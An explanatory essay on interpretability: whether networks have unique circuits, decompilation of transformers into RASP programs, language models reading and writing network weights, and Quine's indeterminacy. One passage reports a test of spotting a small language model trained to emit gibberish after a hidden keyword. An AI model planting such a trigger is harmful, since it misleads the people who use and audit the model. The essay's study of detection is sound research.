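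Networks can also store variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which an activation's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. A search limited to linear maps could miss such a variable. Geiger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a large language model, but researchers mostly search with linear maps and so would be slow to find one. Sutter and colleagues point out that a linear search cannot show that networks store variables linearly, because it assumes they do. They lean towards the linear view but say they cannot justify it formally.

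Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Suppose its activation g is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Another activation, n, controls the verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive, and n is −1 for both words because both are singular.

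A linear map can include the coordinate n + g, which is −4 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Swapping the value for "woman" into a sentence about a man raises the coordinate by 6, and a rotation splits this increase equally between n and g. This raises n from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". The model doesn't use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, since g is connected to nothing. It only appears to because the swap carried information from g to n.

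The same thing can happen with a more plausible algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. *Parasite Features* reports a search for a "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had failed to find one, but slightly more flexible linear maps succeeded. Swapping the variable changed the model's answers by ten, as expected. But removing the two directions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on those directions, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores them, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

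## Many circuits for one task in language models

Méloux and colleagues could test so many circuits because their networks had only a few neurons. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counted 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. The number of possible subsets of these connections has 9,781 digits, which is too many to test one by one, so researchers rely on search methods that usually return one circuit for each task. If another search finds a different circuit that works just as well, the two could be rival explanations or parts of one larger mechanism.

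### Removing connections

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. The heads copy information from one word to another, and the MLP block processes each word's activations separately. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so it can affect any later component. Researchers represent each of these influences as a connection. A head has three separate inputs. The query and key inputs determine which words it reads, and the value input determines what it copies from them.

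Many studies use a task called indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to". A circuit gets this example right if it makes "Ann" more probable than "Bob", so random guessing would score 50%.

One popular search method, ACDC, starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. It cuts a connection by replacing the value that passes along it with the value from an altered prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, the connection stays removed; otherwise, ACDC restores it. Other methods estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, or train a mask that switches connections on and off.

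Researchers then score the circuit on its accuracy when everything else is cut, the accuracy of the rest of the network, and the share of connections it keeps. A good circuit is small and accurate, and the network should fail without it. The scores also depend on what replaces the missing values, because a value from an altered prompt still carries information about that prompt and a zero doesn't.

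### Two circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used zeros for the connections left out of a circuit. They trained a mask to find one circuit for the naming task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two resulting circuits, A with 1,158 connections and B with 1,289, both got every example right. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Their components overlapped by 64.2%, so they use many of the same parts but connect them differently.

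The penalty made the overlap unusually low. When only the random seed changed, two circuits for the same task shared 18.5% of their combined connections. Other search methods were also inconsistent. ACDC found different circuits when the arbitrary order in which it checked the heads within each layer changed, and a gradient-based method did so when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.

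Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits had 929 connections on average and were 99.6% accurate. Together they used 7,382 connections, almost a quarter of the network, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. Those 11 alone scored over 90%. The researchers searched among them and found a path of three connections that scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

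The 20 circuits look less independent than their low overlap suggests. They differ in almost all their connections, but they share a path of three connections that can do most of the task. Without that path, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even this path contains nothing indispensable. One reason is what happened when they cut its connections from the otherwise complete network:

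| Connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Cutting one connection breaks the path, but the network still gets the answer, so it must have another way to reach it. Cutting two disables that other way as well. The three connections therefore matter together, although a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

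Their other reason is that the prompts come in two forms. The answer is the first person named in one form, as in the sentence about the coin, and the second person named in the other. When they searched for a circuit for each form separately, they found small circuits that worked well without any of the three connections. But a circuit for only one form needs to do less. For example, it could always favour the first name without identifying who gave the coin to whom.

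The three-connection path may not compute that either. It carries nothing to the head's query and key inputs, so which words the head reads cannot depend on the sentence. The path could still favour the right name by counting, since "Bob" appears twice and "Ann" once. The full network may do something more elaborate, in which case the path would be sufficient for most examples but a poor description of how the network usually solves them.

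### A theorem about many small contributions

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to the score of the right answer. The first and last together add 5 points, and so do the middle two, although the two pairs share no connections. Each additional connection doubles the number of subsets. Once there are more subsets than distinguishable results, at least two subsets must give the same result.

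For circuits that keep s out of E connections, the condition is

(number of ways to choose s from E) > K

where K is the number of distinguishable results over all the test examples. The proof counts one connection for each head and MLP block, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 for GPT-2 small. There are at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ subsets of any one size. Each extra example multiplies K, however. If every example had only ten distinguishable results, 46 examples would give 10⁴⁶ combinations, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Guaranteeing two circuits with little overlap takes more subsets still.

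The theorem also assumes that the effects of connections are at least approximately additive, and it leaves out the steps in which a real model rescales its activations. Cutting 97% of a network's connections to isolate a circuit may be too large a change for this approximation to hold.

The theorem also assumes that the full network favours its answer by some margin, and that cutting connections changes each score by less than half that margin. The argument needs this assumption to show that the circuits' results match the full network's, because the counting shows only that two circuits give similar results to each other. The theorem describes a way for a network to have many circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

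### Exclusive and coexisting alternatives

The programmer compiled only one of the 312 sources for the counting loop, so learning that it used *for* would rule out every version with *while*. Circuits A and B, however, are both present in GPT-2's weights, so a fuller account of the model can include both. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the whole mechanism.

Earlier studies had found that some parts of a language model can compensate when others are disabled. Chen, Jin and colleagues recount that the researchers who introduced the naming task found backup heads in GPT-2, which do little until someone disables the main heads and then take over their function. Other researchers found the same kind of compensation after disabling a whole layer, and named it the hydra effect.

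*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how such spares lead to several circuits. Suppose a component is active if it receives a signal from P or from Q. If a search cuts P first, nothing changes because Q still activates the component, so the search leaves P out of the circuit. Q is then essential and stays in. A search that cuts Q first keeps P instead. Each circuit is accurate and as small as possible, but neither shows that the network has two routes.

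If a network had ten such "or" gates with two inputs each, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, all incomplete descriptions of one mechanism. Chen, Yang and colleagues recover the missing inputs by also running the test in reverse, starting with the altered prompt and restoring the original values one at a time. Restoring either P or Q is enough to activate the component, so this test finds both. It misses inputs to an "and" gate, because restoring only one has no effect, but the ordinary test finds those.

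A and B do not seem to be spares of this kind. If they were, the network should still work without A, because it would keep 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, but its accuracy was 46.2%. Either both circuits need the 96 connections they share, or B works only when other parts of the network are not interfering with it. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe their circuits as already active during the model's normal operation. But running a circuit alone shows what it can do after everything else is cut, which may differ from what it does in the complete network.

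### Seventy-five circuits and a shared core

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more random words, and then repeats the first five. The model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

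In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections if they came from different frequency bands and 38.5% if they came from the same band. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with new words, whatever their frequency. Adding the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on that condition, so these connections were not specialised to it.

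The connections common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, recovering only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But in every model above 70 million weights, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99%. Because this shared core includes every connection found in a majority of conditions, no single circuit has to contain all of it, and it can include several interchangeable routes if the network has them.

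The connections common to all conditions also included most of a known copying mechanism. One head records which word came before each word. A later head, called an induction head, uses that record to find where the current word appeared earlier and copies the word that followed it. In the model with 1 billion weights, every induction head was common to all five conditions.

To check that the method could find functional differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer harmed copying but not recall from the table, and disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse, so these networks used different mechanisms for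 the two rules.

The same circuit search detected the difference in all six networks. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, and each worked almost perfectly on the other's test data. Circuits for different rules shared 21% and were 57.7% accurate on each other's rule, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore distinguish mechanisms that handle different inputs. However, no network in the check had two mechanisms for the same input, as real redundancy would require.

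Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude only that the search is unstable and that several circuits can perform the same function. To show that the model contains several independent pathways, they would have had to disable more than one circuit in the same model. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, and the majority core again recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

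How similar two circuits look also depends on the units they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits of whole components with circuits of single neurons, in five models and six tasks. The component circuits were very consistent within a task, but disabling one task's circuit harmed another task about as much as disabling the other task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. A search that keeps returning the same components may therefore have found parts that the model uses for almost every task.

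Scoring a circuit by its components can also overstate its accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, the accuracy of the part common to all conditions rose by 85 percentage points in the largest model. Most of that accuracy came from connections the search had left out.

### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

Mahale disputes the idea that different circuits are samples of one mechanism. Mahale tested whether two analysts with reasonable but different settings would give compatible accounts of the same model, as an audit would require. The study used GPT-2 small and the naming task, and varied the search method, replacement values, scoring and several other choices. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. In about 48% of the circuits, the behaviour was located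 mainly in early layers, and in 44% it was mainly in late ones.

Mahale also checked which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples on average, but some agreement is due to chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

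κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. These circuits scored 0.015, so Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

However, many of these circuits hardly performed the task. A third had only ten connections, and average accuracy at different sizes ranged from 51% to 95%. Circuits that are close to guessing have no shared ability for kappa to measure. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so even the accurate circuits tended to fail on different examples. This difference in behaviour could mean that the circuits use different mechanisms, or that each has lost a different part of the same mechanism.

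The figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues are consistent with a low kappa for their own circuits. In the four larger models, the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. If their mistakes were unrelated, pairs of circuits would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples, and they actually agreed on 78% to 93%.

The shared core is better evidence for a common mechanism, as is an experiment that swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. The swaps took place in the complete model, so they show that it handles rare and common words in much the same way, but they do not directly compare two circuits.

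The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method and each model's threshold fixed. Mahale changed the method and allowed circuits of between 10 and 10,000 connections. Circuits could be interchangeable when only the words change but not when the method and circuit size do. Size explains only part of the disagreement, because when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random sets of connections.

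### Every subset of twelve neurons

A poor search can miss circuits. Yavuz (2026) avoided this problem in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* by studying groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

Each question had two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, a model has to identify the character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the correct one ("Scar"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

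| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* | Questions where separate subsets each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last column counts questions where two subsets that share no neurons could each change the answer. These subsets are sufficient in a different sense from circuits A and B, since they can change an answer inside a working model but cannot produce one alone.

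An earlier experiment in the same study shows why the choice of replacement matters. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons did not appear to encode which city was right, even though the model needed them. A circuit search that uses zeros, like the one by Chen, Jin and colleagues, could therefore keep connections that the model needs but that carry no information about which answer is right.

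Separate subsets of neurons that each change the answer need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by 4 points and each of the 12 neurons reduces this lead by slightly more than 1. Any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so there are 495 smallest subsets, and the 12 neurons can be split into three groups that share no members. If the lead were 7 points, changing the answer would take seven neurons, and any two groups of seven would overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, but the number of alternatives depends on the size of the lead.

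The results fit this description fairly well. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory. Adding up the effects of single neurons, with an overall scaling factor, explained 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets. A complete account of such a group would list all 12 neurons and how much each contributes, and every sufficient subset would follow from that list.

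## Networks built from a program, and trained networks turned back into programs

Researchers can't check a circuit found in GPT-2 against a source program, because no one wrote one for GPT-2 to follow. They can instead start with a program and build a network that carries it out. Someone who sees only the weights can then try to recover the program, and the researchers can compare the result with the original.

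### RASP and Tracr

RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. (Transformers are networks made of attention heads and MLP blocks, such as GPT-2.) A RASP program works out a value for every position in a sequence. These two lines count how often each symbol occurs:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

Given the sequence a b a, the first line records which positions hold the same symbol. Positions 1 and 3 match themselves and each other, and position 2 matches only itself. The second line counts each position's matches, giving 2, 1, 2. Another operation, aggregate, averages a value over the selected positions, and map applies a function to each position separately. An attention head can carry out select and aggregate, and an MLP block can carry out map.

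The Tracr compiler translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Like javac, it may produce the same output from two different sources. Suppose a third line applies a function to count. The functions "absolute value of x" and "x if x is above 0, otherwise 0" differ at −3, but a count is never negative. If the weights only have to be right for values that can occur, both versions can compile to the same weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, thought that different programs in their dataset might have the same weights because their compiled transformers accepted few possible inputs.

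They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a decompiler on the pairs of programs and weights. Of 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and for 73% it produced a program that did the same thing as the original. So almost half of the decompiled programs were different from the original but equivalent to it. One of these differed only in which of the two functions above it used.

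Some of these differences may be unavoidable because both programs compile to the same weights, while others may be mistakes about the algorithm. Recompiling each program with Tracr and comparing the weights would distinguish the two cases.

Thurnherr and Riesen did not expect their decompiler to work on trained networks. The weights Tracr produces are mostly zeros in regular patterns, while training produces dense and irregular weights. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it could decompile.

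### A Breakout player written by a language model

Tracr follows fixed rules, but a language model can write weights from its own plan. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write networks that play small video games, including Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested whether other models could turn the weights back into a program.

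The Breakout network has 600 inputs, which show where six kinds of object are on a 10 × 10 grid. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and an output for each of six actions. Counting the constants, it has

(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486 weights

Astra had the game's source code but could not run any code or test the network. Astra made only 815 of the weights nonzero. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. The trained network was probably a weak baseline, since other researchers have reported much higher scores from training.

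Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also wrote networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, and these networks averaged 515. Its network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra was therefore working from the code it was given, not reproducing a network from its training data.

These networks seem to have a source program in a fairly literal sense. Knowing a good strategy came first, and translating it into weights was a separate skill. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released two months before Astra, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its network scored only 31. Astra's program scored 696, and its networks averaged 457.

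When Astra wrote the network, it described the design. Only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and another session of Astra, and asked each to translate the network into Python. Both also had the game's rules and source code. The models could use Python to analyse the weights, but were told not to run the network, run any of its layers or simulate the game. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

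Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Both models also described the six units the same way Astra had when it wrote them. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores.

### What the readers' agreement shows

The readers may have agreed partly because they interpret networks in similar ways. Astra also wrote the network, so it might have been inclined to find the kind of plan it would write. Opus comes from another company, but it was probably trained on much of the same code. Both had the game's source code, which made the ball's direction and landing column obvious things to look for.

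Shared habits cannot explain the match in 49,189 states, because that test compared each program with the network, not with the other program. Even when told nothing about the game, both readers worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid and wrote programs that gave the network's outputs for every board. They also decompiled weaker Breakout networks by other models, including one that scored 1, and reproduced their mistakes, which a reader that simply assumed a sensible strategy would not have done.

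The names that readers give to a network's parts are less reliable. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested Opus 5.5 on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The vehicle classes are usually numbered 0, 1, 8 and 9, but the experiment changed these numbers to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus could still tell from the weights that the four outputs belonged together, but it named them from its memory of the usual order. Every name was therefore wrong, and the output for aeroplanes became "bird". Similarly, the Breakout weights can show that a unit responds to certain squares, but calling one of those squares "the ball" requires some knowledge of the game.

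Agreement between readers is also weak evidence that no other program would fit. For example, two Java decompilers may both print a *for* loop when the programmer wrote *while*. In the Breakout case, though, the writer's own description supports the readers' account of the steps.

A program can match a network in every real game and still differ from it on boards that cannot occur in a game. Opus 5.5 wrote a Breakout network whose decision units have weights of 3 or −3. On boards that can occur, these units are always fully on or off, so a list of rules describes them exactly. On impossible boards they can take values in between, and the rules no longer describe them. The decision units in Astra's network have weights between 200 and 1,000 and are fully on or off on every board, so the programs for that network match it even on impossible boards.

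### Tasks without a ready-made program

Breakout suits this approach because a few rules are enough to play it well. Goworek and colleagues also tried a task without such rules, asking Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again with two hidden layers of 32 units. Astra had no access to the images. Its three networks classified 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of test images correctly, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same shape.

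Astra used a similar plan each time. The first layer was meant to detect strokes, loops and areas of ink, and the second to compare them with several imagined versions of each digit. This worked fairly well for 0s and 1s but got at most 23% of 9s right. Training evidently produced weights that use a much better method.

Despite the gap, the trained network may still have a readable program. A very short program that compares each test image with the average image of each digit gets 82% right. Astra may have done badly mainly because it had no images to learn from. But the experiment gives no reason to think that a model that can read networks built from a program will also be able to read trained ones.

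Networks built from a program have very different weights from trained ones. In Astra's Breakout network, the typical non-zero weight is about 10 and the largest is 1,000. A trained Breakout network uses nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08 and none as large as 9.

Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra could look at the weights of four trained game networks and name each game. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that this experiment used only raw weights, while Takehi and colleagues' work on language models also used Python. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of Takehi and colleagues' results rest on only three or four correct answers. Goworek and colleagues repeated the naming test three times each with Astra and Opus 5.5, and every answer was right. When they shuffled the weights, both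 models did no better than chance.

However, naming a game takes less understanding than decompiling a network. The first layer's weights are largest for squares where objects often appear, so a picture of these weights resembles the game's board. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game, but it incorrectly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand on the hole and choose the action that normally does nothing.

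Astra had similar trouble with small language models. Given a normal model and one that the researchers had trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword, it picked out the altered model in all ten runs but never found the keyword.

### Translating a trained transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovers programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. The models were small, in the style of GPT-2, and each learned a single task, such as sorting numbers or copying a string. The method first rewrites the whole model as a program in a version of RASP, then shortens the program.

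At each position, the model starts with the sum of two lists of numbers, one for the symbol and one for its position. An attention head decides how much one position should read from another by multiplying a quantity from the first by a quantity from the second. Leaving out the weights, this product expands into four terms:

(symbol₁ + position₁)(symbol₂ + position₂) = symbol₁·symbol₂ + symbol₁·position₂ + position₁·symbol₂ + position₁·position₂

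Each term becomes a *select* line in the program. The first term, for example, compares two symbols, and the last compares two positions. The head's output similarly splits into an average of the symbols it read and an average of their positions. The program's variables can therefore hold meaningful quantities, such as the share of each letter so far, instead of unexplained activations.

The same expansion works in later layers, but it doesn't explain the MLP blocks, which the program calls as functions. It also can't exactly expand the step before each block, in which the model divides its activations by a measure of their spread. This measure changes with the input, so the translation is exact only if dividing by a fixed number would work just as well.

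The translated program grows very quickly with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so there are five times as many. The method also tries to split each MLP block into a separate function for each variable, which doubles the number again. Two variables become 20 after one layer, 200 after two and 2,000 after three. In the fourth layer, each head compares every variable with every other, which takes

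4 × 2,000² = 16,000,000 lines

For one four-layer model, the complete program has 16,201,616 lines.

Any transformer of this type, even one with random weights, has such a translation if it meets the condition about dividing by a fixed number. The existence of a RASP program for a model is therefore no evidence that the model uses a simple algorithm. The full translation involves very little choice, since its lines come directly from the weights, but making it readable requires choices.

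### Making the program shorter

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by training a mask, as some circuit searches do, to cut as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. They put a constant in place of each cut connection, then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "same symbol" or "previous position".

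They score each program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs for which it gives the same answer as the model at every position that matters. They report the shortest program that scores at least 90%, a threshold they chose by judgement and describe as common sense. They applied the threshold after removing connections. Substituting operations from the library then took two of the programs they print below it, one from 92% to 80% and the other from 94% to 86%.

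One of their programs handles nested brackets, with *a* for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing one. Brackets can be at most four deep, and after each symbol the model has to say what may come next. In plainer notation, the whole program is:

```
1  shares = average of the symbols so far
2  scores = f(shares)
3  totals = scores
4  answer = yes for each symbol whose total is above 0
```

Line 1 calculates what share of the string so far each symbol makes up, including a marker at the start. After *a a b*, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for *a* and 1/4 for *b*. Line 2 applies a function to these shares, and lines 3 and 4 turn the result into a yes or no for each possible next symbol.

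The important rule is hidden in line 2, one of the model's MLP blocks. The researchers inferred it from the function's outputs for sample inputs. The rule allows another *a* if the share of *a* minus the share of *b* is less than four times the marker's share. It allows a *b* if there are more *a*s than *b*s, and it allows the string to end if there are equally many. After *a a b*, the difference is 1/4, which is less than 4/4, so another *a* is allowed. A *b* is also allowed, but the string cannot end yet.

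The program's structure was extracted from the weights automatically, but a person described the rule, as was common. Across the programs Huang and colleagues print, library operations replaced only 19% of the MLP functions.

### Which models have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their models on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a transformer will work on longer inputs if a short RASP program can do the task. They therefore expected to find short programs only in models that passed the test on longer sequences.

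For each of eight algorithmic tasks, at least one model could handle the longer inputs, and the method found a short program for all eight. The tests also covered 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, like the bracket strings. Models for 14 of the languages passed the test on longer inputs, and the method could decompile models for 9 of those 14. It could not decompile any model that failed that test.

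The greatest reduction was for the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, where the method cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The three lines calculate each letter's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and choose the letter with the highest score. The program from a one-layer model for the same task started with 56 lines and ended up equivalent to these three.

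A further experiment with ten new models for each algorithmic task gave less consistent results. In the task of finding the majority in three interleaved strings, none of the ten models passed the longer test, but two could be decompiled. In a copying task, all ten passed, but only seven could be decompiled.

Whether a model can be decompiled also depends on the range of inputs on which the program must match it. Huang and colleagues tested six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs. Three of the six could be decompiled when the program had to match the model only up to length 50. For the five languages where the method failed even though the models did well on longer inputs, the problem was the step that divides by the spread of the activations. A failure therefore shows that this method found no short program for those inputs, though one may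 exist.

### Several programs that match

The ten models for each task had the same architecture and differed only in their random seeds. The table shows how many different circuits and programs were recovered from the models that could be decompiled.

| Task | Models decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Sort numbers | 10 | 1 | 2 |
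| Copy a string with no repeated symbol | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy a string with no repeated pair | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Reverse a string | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Seven circuits can give the same program because the program doesn't specify where in the network each step happens. If one model counts letters in its first head and another does so in its third, the program is the same. So some of the differences among circuits are only differences in where the steps happen.

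These ten models have different weights, however, so each could have a single correct explanation. The pruning runs test uniqueness more directly because they keep the model fixed. Huang and colleagues shortened the program for each of 21 models several times, with different penalties for length, and looked at every result that matched the model on more than 90% of inputs. These results were all the same program for 10 of the models, but included at least two different programs for the other 11.

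For 17 of the 21 models, every alternative circuit either contained the reported one or was part of it, so the programs were longer or shorter versions of much the same program. The other four models each had at least one alternative that left out some of the reported connections and added others. These four are the most likely to have alternatives that conflict with the reported circuit, although different connections can still carry out the same algorithm.

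A single training run gives a clearer case of two algorithms. The model had to copy a string in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. After copying 3 5 3 from the string 3 5 3 7, it should find the earlier place where 3 followed 5 and copy the next symbol, 7.

After 3,300 training steps, the model did this with two separate comparisons. One matched places where the symbol just before was a 3, and the other matched places where the symbol before that was a 5. The model added the two scores, so the place that met both conditions scored highest. By the end of training, an MLP block combined the last three symbols into one variable, with a separate value for each of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible combinations, and the model used that variable to find the right place with a single comparison. The change is like replacing separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single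 feature for "blue square".

The two versions of the model were almost equally accurate, with 99.8% and 99.7% on the longest inputs, so one can tell very little from their outputs about which algorithm each one used. The program from the earlier version gets 99% of strings right, so it must agree with the final model on at least 98% of them. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from the final model agrees with it on only 91%. Someone choosing a program for the final model by match accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that describes the earlier model.

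The better reason to prefer the 91% program is that it came from the final model's weights. Pruning can only remove or simplify parts of the model, so each line of the program corresponds to a particular head or MLP block. This correspondence is a stronger requirement than matching outputs, but the program, like a circuit run alone, may not show how the complete model works.

Choosing the shortest program gives everyone the same rule for picking one from several, but that program may not be the one the network learned. The XOR formulas with an unnecessary check suggest that training may not produce the shortest procedure.

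A short matching program shows that a few parts of the model are enough to reproduce most of its answers, and that a person can follow what those parts do. Showing that it is the only such program would require ruling out the others. This is more feasible for three lines than for 16 million, because a fixed library allows a limited number of three-line programs and a computer could test them all. But the test would cover only the operations in the library, which lacks most of the MLP functions in these programs, including the one that checks the brackets.

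## Lost source and absent source

Suppose the programmer who wrote the counting loop has lost the file. The bytecode fits at least 312 sources, but the programmer typed only one. If a backup turned up with `while` and a variable called `tries`, anyone who had guessed `for` and `i` would have been wrong. Now suppose two researchers disagree about which algorithm GPT-2 uses. A backup of GPT-2 would not settle the disagreement, because it would contain the same weights they already have.

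Premise 3 of the argument is that weights stand to their explanation as bytecode stands to its source. Bytecode leaves its source underdetermined, meaning that it doesn't settle which source was compiled, but there is a right answer and a backup could supply it. The explanation of a network may instead be indeterminate, meaning that there is no right answer.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew this distinction while writing about translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai", and a linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist then says "gavagai?" when other animals appear and notes whether the speaker agrees. A second linguist writes down "undetached rabbit part". A rabbit's undetached parts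 are present whenever the rabbit is, so the speaker's answers fit both translations.

The linguists could point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit", but it is also the right answer for parts if the second linguist translates the speaker's words for "is the same as" as "is part of the same rabbit as".

Noam Chomsky objected that this is nothing special, because scientific theories always go beyond the evidence and no one concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine agreed that theories of physics go beyond the evidence, but replied that choosing one settles what the facts are. He argued that the choice between the two dictionaries stays open even after that, given "the whole truth about nature".

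*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* turns this into a test for two incompatible accounts that fit all the same possible evidence. If the physical facts are compatible with only one of them, the choice is merely underdetermined. If the two accounts are compatible with exactly the same physical facts, the choice is indeterminate. A critic can accept the test and still reject Quine's conclusion about translation. Facts about the speaker's brain, or about what causes them to say "gavagai", might favour one dictionary even if the speaker's behaviour doesn't.

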